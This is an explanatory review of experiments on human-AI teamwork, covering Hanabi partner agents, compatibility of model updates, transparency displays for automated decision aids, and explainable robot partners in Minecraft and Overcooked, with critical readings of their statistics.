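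Three participants scored 24 in a game with the other-play agent, and all three gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. Over three games, one of them earned 70 points with the other-play agent and 35 with SmartBot. Experienced players rated the other-play agent lower than novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which an unpredictable partner prevents. That is plausible, but the experiment measured only how well players felt they understood the agents. Nobody asked the players to predict either agent's next move, so a player who disliked the other-play agent may have been able to predict it fairly well.

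*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 241 people and eight agents. Each participant played four games with each of two agents, and the last three games with each agent counted. The researchers added up answers to six statements, such as "I understand the bot's intentions", to get a teamwork rating.

The team's score correlated with this rating at 0.35, but that figure included RandomBot, which plays random legal moves and which people disliked. Without RandomBot the correlation was 0.20, so score accounted for only about 4% of the variation in how people rated their partner. An agent's average score with separately trained versions of itself predicted the ratings slightly better, at 0.23, and the variety of its actions did better still, at 0.30. These comparisons are shaky because only seven agents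 remained and each has only one value for variety.

SmartBot and the other-play agent got similar ratings this time. Siu and colleagues present this as support for the earlier result, but it looks more like a partial failure to reproduce it. A less expert group of participants might explain the change, since the earlier participants were mostly experienced players and the novices among them rated the two agents similarly. Some of the highest ratings went to off-belief agents, which are learned agents whose training starts from play that uses only the facts of the game and no conventions, so people don't dislike learned agents in general.

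The participants also had a button for marking a partner's last move as questionable. The agent should have known that the card was unplayable in 43% of the marked plays, and that it was playable in 13% of the marked discards. These are plain blunders, and distrust of an agent that makes them is at least partly warranted. Most of the marked moves were not blunders of this kind, however, and presumably many of them had a purpose that the player could not see.

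Agents can also learn from how people play. In a 2021 contest at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, 21 people each played two games of Hanabi with seven anonymous agents. In *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*, Kantack (2021) describes the winner, which he trained to play alongside an imitation of his own decisions. Without explaining its reasoning to its partners, the agent averaged 16.5 points with these strangers, four more than the previous champion. Pairs of people on one online Hanabi site average about 17.

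### When a better machine makes a worse team

People who have learned to predict a machine's behaviour can lose that ability when its developer updates it. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will need to come back to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. If the doctor keeps relying on it for those patients, she may make worse decisions than before.

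An experiment tested this with online workers in a game about an assembly line. An AI called Marvin labels objects as defective or not, and the worker either accepts the label or gives up the reward to get a perfect check. The true labels are random, so workers can't learn the task itself, only when Marvin fails, for example on blue squares. Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through 150 rounds. After that, its new errors fell within the old pattern for some workers and outside it for others.

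In a hypothetical batch of 100 objects, scored with the experiment's payoffs, Marvin is at first wrong on all 20 blue squares and right on everything else. After the update, it is wrong on 15 objects, either 15 of the blue squares or 15 other objects.

| What the worker does | Before the update | After: errors stay among blue squares | After: errors move elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | $0.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
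| Checks only the blue squares | $3.20 | $3.20 | $0.20 |
| Checks exactly the objects Marvin gets wrong | $3.20 | $3.40 | $3.40 |

If the errors move, a worker who keeps checking blue squares accepts 65 right labels and 15 wrong ones, and earns 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents. They would earn more by accepting everything, so an outdated mental model is worse here than none. A worker who later learns the new pattern earns 20 cents more per batch than with the old version, so it takes 15 batches to make up for the $3.00 lost on the first batch.

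The real workers showed the same pattern. When an update moved Marvin's errors to different cases, teams did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because the workers had to relearn when to trust it. Updates that added no new errors improved performance.

Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the invented example this is 65 out of 80, or 81%, when the errors move. Compatibility can be much lower after ordinary retraining. The researchers trained classifiers on 200 examples and again on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The larger training set always improved the classifiers, but compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%. Adding a penalty for new errors during training raised compatibility, at first with little loss of accuracy and then with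 larger losses.

### Misunderstanding or unreliability?

The update experiment is good evidence that machines' mistakes don't fully explain why people do badly with them, and that reducing those mistakes would not be enough to solve the problem. Marvin made fewer mistakes, but the team still did worse. Flight 214 also supports this, because the autothrottle did not malfunction.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) separated the two causes by holding the machine's accuracy fixed and varying how easily people could learn its errors. It used the same assembly-line game, with 25 workers in each condition. At the same accuracy, teams earned more when one simple rule, such as "red and square", described Marvin's failures than when it took two such rules. The researchers excluded the worst-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying, but this may also have removed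 some who tried and never worked out the pattern.

Another approach is to tell people where the machine fails, without changing the machine. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tests "behaviour descriptions", which detail how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. In its experiments, 225 participants detected fake reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. The descriptions could raise the combined accuracy of person and AI by helping people spot the AI's failures and rely on it more where it was accurate. The AI was the same with and without the descriptions, so its unreliability cannot explain the difference.

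But errors do separate harm when they follow no pattern that the person can see. In one condition of *Beyond Accuracy*, Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and on 15% of the others. A worker who knew this perfectly would check everything that fitted the rule and accept the rest, earning on average 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent for each accepted object instead of 4. No understanding based on the visible features could recover the other 3 cents. The actual workers did worse than this, and the share who made the best choice stayed close to half and hardly improved with practice. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI error, so it is hard to say how often real systems resemble this condition.

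The assembly-line game probably overstates the value of understanding, because the worker can always fall back on a perfect check, whereas a doctor who overrides the machine may also be wrong. The workers learned when Marvin failed but not why, and that was enough for them to decide whether to accept its advice. For that decision, a display of the machine's reasoning would be worth reading only if it helped people find the pattern in its failures.

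In Hanabi, the machine also has to understand its partner. A player in the 2021 experiment complained about the other-play agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". A display of the agent's reasoning might have shown the player how the agent had misread the hint, but it would not have prevented the misreading.

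## Do operators make better decisions when an automated aid shows its reasoning?

Human-factors researchers usually study this with a simulated control task. An automated aid recommends a plan, the operator accepts it or picks another, and the researchers vary how much the screen shows about the basis for the recommendation. Operators with fuller displays often make somewhat better decisions, mainly because they accept more of the aid's correct recommendations. The evidence that fuller displays help them catch incorrect recommendations is weaker and less consistent. It is also often unclear whether the aid's reasoning was the part of the display that helped.

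### The SAT model

Many of these displays follow the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014), Chen, Procci and colleagues took Endsley's three levels of situation awareness and asked what a display would have to show for an operator to reach the same levels of awareness about an autonomous agent:

- Level 1 shows the agent's current state, its goals and the action it proposes.
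- Level 2 shows its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 shows what it predicts will happen, how likely the plan is to succeed, and how uncertain these predictions are.

Experimenters often separate uncertainty from level 3 and add it last. When the search drone turns towards a ridge, level 1 would show that it plans to search the ridge, and level 2 would show the scores that put the ridge ahead of the other routes. Level 3 would show when it expects to arrive and how much battery it will have left, and the uncertainty display might add that the wind could change both.

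An operator does not always need all three levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that someone in a hurry may do well enough with the proposed action and its predicted outcome, without the reasoning. They want operators to rely on an agent only as much as its reliability warrants, and they do not expect trust to rise with transparency, since a person who sees more of an unreliable agent should trust it less.

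*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes an experiment that tested whether the levels improve understanding, using a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for an infantry squad. Participants watched for threats while monitoring the robot through its display, and answered SAGAT-style questions about it. Each participant used four versions of the display. One showed only level 1, and the others successively added the main motive behind the robot's current action (such as saving time), its predictions, and its uncertainty. Participants understood the robot's reasoning better when they saw its predictions than when they saw only levels 1 and 2. They also predicted its future state better, which is less surprising because the display had just shown them a forecast of it. Showing the robot's uncertainty brought no further improvement.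 These modest improvements in tested understanding provide little evidence about decisions, because participants only had to monitor the robot.

### Choosing plans for uncrewed vehicles

Experiments in which people act on an agent's advice address the question more directly. In one type of task, a person defends a military base with uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. A planning agent recommends Plan A and offers Plan B as an alternative, and the person chooses between them.

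*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016) compared three displays for this task. One showed only the basic plan, another added the agent's reasons, and the third also stated what the agent was uncertain about. The agent was wrong in three of every eight missions, because the right choice depended on outside information such as the commander's intent. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, reports that adding the reasons raised people's acceptance of correct advice by 11 percentage points, to 87%. Adding the uncertainty statements raised it to 89%, but this further increase was not reliable.

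The US military's IMPACT project (Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies) ran two further experiments on choosing plans. In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) had 53 students work with an automated planner that was right in five of eight cases. The students made more correct decisions as the display showed more information.

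The experiment cannot show what the agent's reasoning contributed, because all three displays included it. According to Bhaskara, even the simplest display showed how heavily the agent weighed time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage, along with its reasons for each plan. The fuller displays added the projected success of each plan, and then statements about uncertainty, for example that the length of the search was uncertain and that the agent was assuming a short one. The gain therefore came from the added predictions and information about uncertainty.

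A second, smaller IMPACT experiment found no difference in performance between displays. A small experiment could easily miss an improvement of a few percentage points, so this result is weak evidence against the earlier one, but it leaves the earlier result without a clear replication.

More detail can also make things worse. In another series of experiments, an agent called RoboLeader recommended changes to a convoy's route. According to Bhaskara, adding the reason (for example, dense fog in the area) made people only marginally more accurate in accepting and rejecting its recommendations. The fullest display also gave the age of the report, such as one hour, which is accurate and relevant but leaves the operator unsure whether the fog has cleared. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect on Operator Workload*, found that this ambiguous information required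 more effort from operators and led to more complacent behaviour.

### What a fuller display changed, in numbers

The most informative experiment of this type is an Australian study, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024). In it, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles on 200 search missions, with advice from an aid called the Recommender. Which vehicle was better depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily outsiders could spot it. Each mission weighted these three measures differently, and conditions such as rain changed the vehicles' scores. All this information was on the screen, so a student could in principle work out the right answer without advice. Students had 25 seconds to accept the Recommender's choice or take the other vehicle, and then learned whether they and the Recommender had been right.

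For half of the missions, the display showed only how heavily the Recommender weighted each measure. For the other half, it also showed bar graphs of the Recommender's scores, with the conditions included in the calculations, and marked the vehicle that scored best on each measure. The Recommender was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had left out a condition or miscalculated its effect. Students could see these errors in the fuller display because a symbol was missing from the graph or a number was wrong. Some of the right recommendations also contained harmless mistakes, so that students could not simply reject the advice whenever they found one.

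| | Less transparent display | More transparent display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Self-rated workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Self-rated trust (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |

In 100 missions with 75 right recommendations, these rates give about 82 or 83 correct decisions with the simpler display and 86 or 87 with the fuller one. Nearly all of the difference comes from missions where the recommendation was right. When the students practised without the Recommender, they averaged 84% correct in one group and 82% in the other, at about 14 seconds per decision. So the Recommender with the simpler display made them faster but apparently no more accurate than working alone. This comparison is rough because the practice came first and lasted only 20 missions.

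Tatasciore and colleagues summarise the choices with two measures from signal detection theory. If H is the share of right advice that a person accepts, F is the share of wrong advice that they accept, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

With the fuller display, people were better at telling right advice from wrong (d′ rose from 1.81 to 2.15), but they also leaned more towards agreeing with the advice (c moved from −0.25 to −0.39). Tatasciore and colleagues warn designers that transparency may lead people to over-rely on incorrect advice.

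The lean towards agreement may be reasonable, though, because the aid was right three times as often as it was wrong. Someone with imperfect judgement should therefore accept its advice when unsure. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the standard formula for the best c is ln(1/3)/d′, or about −0.61 with the simpler display and −0.51 with the fuller one. The students were too reluctant to agree in both cases, but the fuller display brought them closer to the ideal. They also accepted no more wrong advice with it than with the simpler one. The warning would matter more in a job where acting on wrong advice does much more harm than ignoring right advice, or where the aid is less reliable.

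More worryingly, the students did not catch more errors even though the display contained the evidence of every one. They may not have looked closely enough. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants knew the aid's reliability before each block of missions. Fuller displays helped them reject wrong advice from an aid they knew to be less reliable, but not from a more reliable one. This suggests that people use a display to find errors mainly when they expect errors. Tatasciore and colleagues also mention an experiment in which more transparency made people less likely to reject wrong advice and worse at telling right advice from wrong.

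### Confidence scores and reminders to check

If people look for errors when they expect them, showing when errors are likely might help. In the same Australian experiment, 67 of the students also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They learned in training that these labels meant 90% and 60%, and the labels were accurate. By Guo and colleagues' argument, this information should help because the students could not get it from the rest of the screen.

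Showing the Recommender's confidence made no overall difference to accuracy, speed, workload, trust or usability, although the students did pay attention to it. When the Recommender was highly confident, they accepted right advice 91% of the time and rejected wrong advice 64% of the time. When it was only somewhat confident, those rates were 87% and 74%. The changes in accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice roughly cancelled out, and the students' ability to tell right advice from wrong stayed about the same.

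Even a perfect confidence label has limited benefits. On the high-confidence missions, the students' rates imply that about 88% of their decisions were correct. They would have scored 90% by accepting all the advice, so they were slightly too willing to overrule it. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast this with an older study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. In that study, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do better simply by rejecting it. When advice is right 60% of the time, neither accepting all of it nor rejecting all of it works well, and the operator still has to examine the case.

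The confidence label had about the same effect with either display, even though the fuller one included bar graphs in which an operator who saw "somewhat confident" could have found the mistake.

*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested a more direct prompt with the same type of task. When a participant's trust was too high or too low, the system told them to take their time and check the display carefully. Fuller displays again improved accuracy, speed, workload, trust and usability. The prompts did not improve accuracy or increase the benefit of the fuller display.

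Not every experiment finds the improvement. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) reports that more transparency did not make decisions more accurate, but it led people to verify the automation less and to stop taking extra time over high-risk decisions. The study presents both changes as benefits, which is reasonable if accuracy holds up. But people would also behave this way if an explanation reassured them without informing them, and this behaviour could be harmful where errors are rarer or subtler.

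### Explaining the rule beforehand

A designer can also explain once, before the task starts, how an aid works, so the operator has nothing extra to read during the task. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) tested this in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, using a simulated ship and an aid called Caskade that advised whether to turn left or right to avoid another vessel. Student participants first learned the usual rule for this situation, which is to turn right and pass behind the other ship. In an earlier study, Caskade had based its advice only on safety and efficiency, and people often refused its advice to turn left.

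For the new experiment, the researchers built the rule into Caskade. It gave each possible turn three penalties, each of up to 1, for passing too close, straying from the original course, and breaking the rule. It then recommended the turn with the lower total. The 72 students knew that Caskade took the rule into account, so when it recommended a left turn, they could infer that the other considerations had outweighed the rule.

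They followed right advice to turn left 61% of the time, against 48% in the earlier study. They also followed wrong advice less often, at 68% against 85%. Pharmer and colleagues conclude that the explanation helped people comply more appropriately. That may be true, but the evidence is weak:

- The two groups took part in different studies, and the algorithm and the scoring changed along with the instructions. People may have complied more because the advice now fitted what they were told to aim for.
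- The paper elsewhere gives 63% as the earlier rate of compliance with left-turn advice, perhaps for a different set of trials. Compared with that number, there was no improvement.
- It also contradicts itself on safety. The results of the experiment include larger distances between ships than before, while the general discussion describes the distances as equivalent and the predicted improvement as unconfirmed.

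The students still followed wrong advice almost as often as right advice (68% against 72%), so the explanation did not make them good at spotting Caskade's errors.

In a second experiment, all 56 students had the explanation and half also saw a confidence score with each recommendation. This is a proper comparison, and the score made no detectable difference to compliance, trust or the distance between ships. Those who saw it followed wrong advice more often (61% of the time, compared with 51% for the others), but chance could easily account for the difference.

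However, the scores understated how much Caskade's reliability varied. They were 65–69% on hard problems, where Caskade was wrong 41% of the time, and 75–80% on easy ones, where it was never wrong. Both groups also saw the outcome of every decision, and on average they followed the advice on 81% of easy problems but only 64% of hard ones. They had presumably learned from experience much of what they could have learned from the score. Together with the Australian result, this is moderately good evidence that a confidence score adds little in tasks where people get constant feedback. Many real operators get little or no feedback, and a score might help them more.

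### Why the research syntheses disagree

The broadest review of the literature is favourable. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) covers 17 experiments on safety-critical tasks and groups them by what the operator had to do. In six, operators responded to an agent's proposals; in five, they supervised an agent and could step in; and in six, they only monitored it.

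Transparency looked most useful when operators responded to an aid's proposals. Several of those experiments found that people accepted more right proposals and rejected more wrong ones, and none found that accuracy fell. Response times rose in one experiment, fell in two and did not clearly change in another. Supervisors also tended to do better with more transparency. Experiments on pure monitoring showed no clear pattern, partly because almost none of them measured performance. Only two experiments in the review found a higher workload, so Chen and colleagues' worry that extra reading would burden operators has mostly not come true, at least in the laboratory.

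Van de Merwe and colleagues could not pool the results because some papers reported full statistics and others reported almost none. Instead, they counted the experiments in which a measure improved, stayed the same or worsened. This method gives an experiment with ten participants about the same weight as one with 176, and it does not measure the size of the benefit. Twelve of the 17 experiments used people without relevant expertise.

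The most realistic test with experts had mixed results. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) covers three experiments in a full nuclear power plant simulator, and the review gives their results for licensed operators. Operators responded faster, noticed more problems and reported less workload when the displays showed what automatic controllers were doing next to the components they controlled. When separate screens described what an agent running the whole plant was doing, operators performed no better and detected fewer deviations in the process. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the separate screens drew attention away from the plant. The agent was also a different and more powerful kind of automation, which may explain part of the difference.

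According to Pharmer and colleagues, *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) found that transparency improved accuracy and speed and made people depend more on automation. Pharmer and colleagues describe the effect on accuracy as large in their introduction but as small to medium in their discussion. The lower description would fit the Australian experiment, where the fuller display improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong by between 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations. The meta-analysis also defines transparency broadly, to include raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about the algorithm.

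The human-factors engineer Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi is more sceptical. In *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, she counts 81 studies in that meta-analysis and notes that it does not specify the basis for comparing them. For her own analysis, she found 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured task performance. Ten remained after she restricted each analysis to experiments that made the same kind of comparison, for example between a display with one additional type of information about the automation and the same display without it. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, she reports that these ten do not support the conclusion that transparency improves task performance on average.

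This does not show that transparency doesn't work, because the average effect is hard to estimate precisely from ten varied experiments. Rajabiyazdi's method assumes that the true effect varies between settings, which is surely right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the true average benefit were 0.3 standard deviations, that true effects varied around it with a standard deviation of 0.4, and that each experiment measured its own effect with a standard error of 0.3. The standard error of the average would be √((0.4² + 0.3²)/10), or about 0.16. An estimate of exactly 0.3 would then have a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.01 to 0.61, so a worthwhile average benefit would narrowly miss statistical significance.

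The variation in the effect between settings would matter more to a designer than the average. With the same invented numbers, the effect in a new system could plausibly fall anywhere from about −0.7 to 1.3, so a new display could do considerable harm or a great deal of good.

The syntheses conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Including many kinds of display provides enough data to detect a benefit but makes its cause hard to identify, while restricting the review to like-for-like comparisons makes the cause clearer but leaves too few experiments. Transparency, broadly defined, probably helps novices somewhat when they respond to an aid's proposals. The size of the benefit is uncertain, especially since Rajabiyazdi had not yet checked for publication bias, the tendency of null results to stay unpublished.

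### Reasoning, or more facts about the task?

If operators make better decisions when an agent's displayed reasons include facts about the task, they may know more about the task but may understand the agent no better than before. For example, the IMPACT display gives "Panther has pedestrian avoidance technology" as one of the planner's reasons. This tells the operator about a vehicle and would be just as useful in a printed manual. The same goes for the information about fog on RoboLeader's route.

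The SAT levels do not separate reasoning from other information. Level 2 is supposed to contain the reasoning, but much of what experimenters put there is facts about vehicles and terrain. The IMPACT planner displayed its assumption that a search would be short. This counted as uncertainty, although it was a premise of the plan that the operator could reject. All of the experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review also added information cumulatively, so a more transparent display nearly always contained more information of every type.

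The Recommender's bar graphs are harder to interpret because they showed how the aid had reached its choice, including its mistakes, but also did the students' arithmetic for them. When the advice was right, the graphs usually gave students a correct worked solution, which was quicker to check than to produce. Wrong advice came with a solution containing an error, which could mislead students as easily as alert them. This would explain why students accepted more right advice and worked faster but caught no more errors. They may also have understood the Recommender better, but Tatasciore and colleagues did not test that. *Deciphering automation transparency* tests the effect of the extra information without a recommendation.

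Rajabiyazdi's own experiment came closer to showing people only the model's reasoning. Twenty-four chemical engineering students judged whether parts of a hydraulic system needed replacing, with advice from a machine-learning model. The displays showed how much each sensor feature had contributed to the model's prediction, the decision rules the model had followed, or both. Rajabiyazdi found no evidence that presenting a rationale improved reliance or performance. With 24 participants, the experiment could easily have missed an effect, but it doesn't support the idea that seeing how a model reached its answer is what helps people decide.

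## Does it help when person and machine act side by side?

An automated aid that gives advice usually waits for a response. The students who chose between two search vehicles could spend their whole 25 seconds on the display, because reading it was the task. Someone who works alongside a machine has their own job, which stops while they read. The machine keeps working, so the display may be out of date before they look away. A display can therefore improve a person's understanding of the machine and still slow down the team.

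### Building a house with a robot

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* looks for both effects in two experiments with the video game Minecraft. A player and a software robot build a four-level house from 89 pieces. The robot gathers wood and stone and crafts some items, but only the player can place the pieces. They cannot talk to each other and exchange materials through a shared chest.

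The robot chooses its actions using two small decision trees, flowcharts of yes-or-no questions with four possible outcomes each. It uses one tree to guess what the player is doing, such as building or crafting. It uses the other to choose its next job based on that guess and the state of the supplies. The researchers wrote the trees by hand, and the robot switches to a new job-choosing tree for each of the build's five phases.

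Players could always see the game from the robot's point of view. The researchers compared this view alone with two additions, a short status phrase such as "Chop Birch Wood" and the full decision tree with the active branch highlighted. The robot ran on the same trees that were displayed, so the explanation was perfectly faithful, and any harm it did could not have come from unfaithfulness.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display, and the researchers interrupted them every two minutes with SAGAT-style questions. In the second, 30 people aged 18 to 23 built the house themselves, first alone and then once with each display. The aim was to finish as quickly as possible. The researchers told them they would meet three different robots, although all three ran the same program.

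After collecting the data, the researchers noticed that the times for building alone fell into two clusters. They called the 17 faster players experts and the 13 slower ones novices, although even the novices had at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience. The table compares each addition with the basic view.

| | Status phrase | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Watchers: perceiving the scene | No clear difference | No clear difference |
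| Watchers: comprehending how the robot decides | Better | Better, and better than with the phrase |
| Watchers: predicting the robot | No clear difference | Better |
| Novices: building time | Faster | No clear difference, and slower than with the phrase |
| Experts: building time | Slower (one test for both displays) | Slower (one test for both displays) |

The first experiment is good evidence that a display can improve tested understanding, at least of a very simple machine. Participants answered questions about, for example, whether the robot could currently craft an axe or whether it took the player's actions into account. A viewer could work out some of the answers by watching the status phrases change, but the tree contained them outright, so part of the improvement may only be recall of what people had just read.

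The prediction questions required more information. For example, viewers had to say what the robot would do next if the player repeated their current action, and what would have to be true for the robot to mine cobblestone. A viewer who remembered the decision tree could trace the right branch, but the status phrase gave only the outcome of the current decision, which may be why it didn't clearly help.

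The second experiment is much less certain. Its main differences in building time have p-values between about 0.02 and 0.05, which would be modest support even if the researchers had predicted the pattern. They decided to divide the players into novices and experts only after seeing the data. However, they based the division on times from before any player had worked with the robot, so it did not depend on the results it helped to produce. The groups were also small, with 13 novices and 17 experts. The experts' slowdown comes from a single test that pooled the two displays, so it does not establish that each display slowed them down.

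### What reading costs

The paper suggests that the experts could already predict the robot's actions well enough because the researchers had designed it to be helpful, so a display took up their attention and gave them little new information. An invented example shows how the same display could help one player and hinder another, even if both learned the same amount from it.

Suppose players consult the display 20 times during a build. The phrase takes 2 seconds to read and the tree takes 6, so players spend a total of 40 seconds reading the phrase or 120 seconds reading the tree. The phrase prevents three wasted trips, such as fetching wood that the robot was already fetching, and the tree prevents four. A wasted trip takes a novice 30 seconds and an expert, who moves and gathers faster, only 10.

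| Net time saved | Status phrase | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 90 − 40 = 50 s | 120 − 120 = 0 s |
| Expert | 30 − 40 = −10 s | 40 − 120 = −80 s |

These numbers reproduce the pattern in the experiment. For both players, the tree prevents more mistakes than the phrase but is still the worse display.

The evidence that reading was the problem is mixed. Half of the players saw only the tree that chose the robot's jobs, or the corresponding phrase, while the other half also saw the robot's guess about what they were doing. Experts in the first half built faster, which is consistent with this explanation, but the comparison splits just 17 experts into two groups. Players' answers to a workload questionnaire after each build did not differ detectably between displays.

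Practice might also reduce the burden of reading a display. Each player saw a 30-second video and a short tutorial about a display, and then used it for a single house. People who had worked with the tree for a month would probably read it much faster, or know it well enough not to look.

### Reading without having to act

If divided attention were the only problem, a display should help when people can read it without neglecting their work. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024), a later study by a team that included three of the Minecraft researchers, moved the reading to the breaks between rounds. Fifty people played Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and serve as many soups as they can. Each person played four rounds with a machine partner in each of two kitchens. In one kitchen,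 a barrier forces the cooks to pass things to each other. In the other, they can work separately, but they earn more for soups that mix onions and tomatoes, which are easier to make when the cooks work together.

The researchers assigned ten people to each of five conditions. The first two had exactly the same partner:

- People saw the partner's decision tree after each round.
- People never saw the tree.
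- People saw the tree and could edit it, with no time limit.
- The machine retrained itself on the person's play after each round, and then showed its tree.
- The partner was a neural network that showed nothing about its reasoning.

Seeing the tree brought no measurable gain over not seeing it. Nothing else differed between the two groups, so the comparison isolates the tree's effect. But with only ten in each group, a simple comparison needs a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so the study could easily have missed a useful benefit.

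Players also had little to learn from the trees. After the researchers simplified them, the starting trees had only two outcomes for one kitchen and three for the other, and players might have worked these out just by playing. Each outcome was a set of probabilities from which the machine drew its next action at random, so even a player who had memorised the tree could not always tell what the machine would do.

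A player may also understand a partner's weakness without being able to do much about it. Paleja and colleagues describe testing an agent from earlier research in a ring-shaped kitchen. When the person put ingredients on the central counter for the agent to pick up, an efficient way to share the work, the agent froze for about 80% of the remaining time and the team scored nothing. When the person instead circled the kitchen as the agent did, the team scored 40. An explanation might have led the person to adopt the agent's way of playing sooner, but it could not have made the more efficient strategy work.

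The researchers let people edit the tree for this reason. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, people who could edit the tree did better than those who could only see it, and their scores improved over the four rounds. In the kitchen with the barrier, they had no reliable advantage. Editing adds what Johnson and colleagues call directability. Because it changes the machine as well as what the person knows about it, the higher scores may reflect a better partner rather than a better understanding of it. Editing also didn't suit everyone, and ratings of the interface's usability varied widely around an average of 58.

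The neural network got the best results overall, but it was the stronger player from the start. In simulated games with the partners it had trained with, it averaged 403 points in the first kitchen and 295 in the second, compared with 315 and 171 for the tree-based machine. Its success is therefore weak evidence on whether it is better to hide or show the reasoning. A machine simple enough to display in full may be worse at the job, and here the display did not make up for the weaker play.

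In an earlier experiment, the participants did not play the game themselves. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, asked 124 students with no background in AI to follow an agent through 14 decisions in a simple strategy game. At each decision, the agent had to attack one of four targets. The students predicted which one it would choose, then saw its choice along with whatever explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions.

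The agent estimates its future score separately for six kinds of event, such as damaging an enemy fort or destroying a friendly one. If Q_c(s, a) is the future score of type c that it expects from action a in situation s, then its total estimate is

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a),

and it takes the action with the highest total. One group of students saw the separate estimates as bars. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the features of the game map that most affect each estimate. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

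Students who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. The bars also showed that the agent predicted heavy penalties for hitting its own side, although after training it appeared never to do so unless it had no other option. It had learned these estimates while it was still making random moves. Only eight of the 124 students noticed the problem, and all eight had seen the bars.

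However, no group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions. At three of them, the students with both explanations did worst and those with neither did best. At one of these three, a student without explanations correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. Students with more information tried to take all of it into account and rejected the simple answer. At two other decisions, where the agent's choice was counter-intuitive, no group did better than chance.

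The students had eight minutes for most decisions, but the group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, against 10 times for the other three groups combined. Using both explanations also added more time than the sum of what each added alone. Evidently, people can have too much to read even when, like these students, they have nothing else to do. Anderson and colleagues suggest providing explanations on demand, since at four of the decisions at least three-quarters of the students without any explanation predicted correctly.

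### Displays that people like

In the second Minecraft experiment, players rated the robot that showed its tree as more intelligent than the one with the basic view, although all three robots were identical. They also felt closer to it and reported a better working relationship. These ratings combine novices and experts, yet the novices built no faster with the tree, and the displays apparently slowed the experts down.

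Players trusted the robot with the tree more, but only in the half of the sample that did not see its guess about them. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* overstates this in its discussion as a finding about all users. In Overcooked, where each person used only one kind of partner, the paper does not report a difference in ratings between people who saw the tree and people who didn't. The Minecraft players could compare a robot that explained itself with one that did not, which may have made the display seem more valuable.

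A richer display also led people to trust a robot more in *A tale of two explanations*, a study by Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019). The robot learned from 64 human demonstrations to open medicine bottles, some of which have safety caps. It is difficult to see how a person opens a safety cap, because that depends on how hard the hand pushes or squeezes. The robot used a planner to work out a sequence of steps, such as grasp, push and twist, combined with a model that chose the next action based on the forces the robot sensed.

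Participants watched the robot at work and then rated how much they trusted it. Some saw a real-time display of its internal decisions, while others got a text summary of its key actions, such as pushing the cap three times and twisting it three times. The real-time display raised trust more than the summary did, but the two differed in timing, form and amount of detail, so it's unclear which of these mattered. The participants also had no task of their own. A nurse preparing medicines next to the robot might well have preferred the one-line summary.

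Edmonds and colleagues found that the forms of explanation that best fostered trust did not necessarily correspond to the parts of the system that contributed most to its performance. Someone who chooses a display by asking people which version they trust might therefore show the most reassuring part of the machine and leave out the part that best explains its successes and failures.

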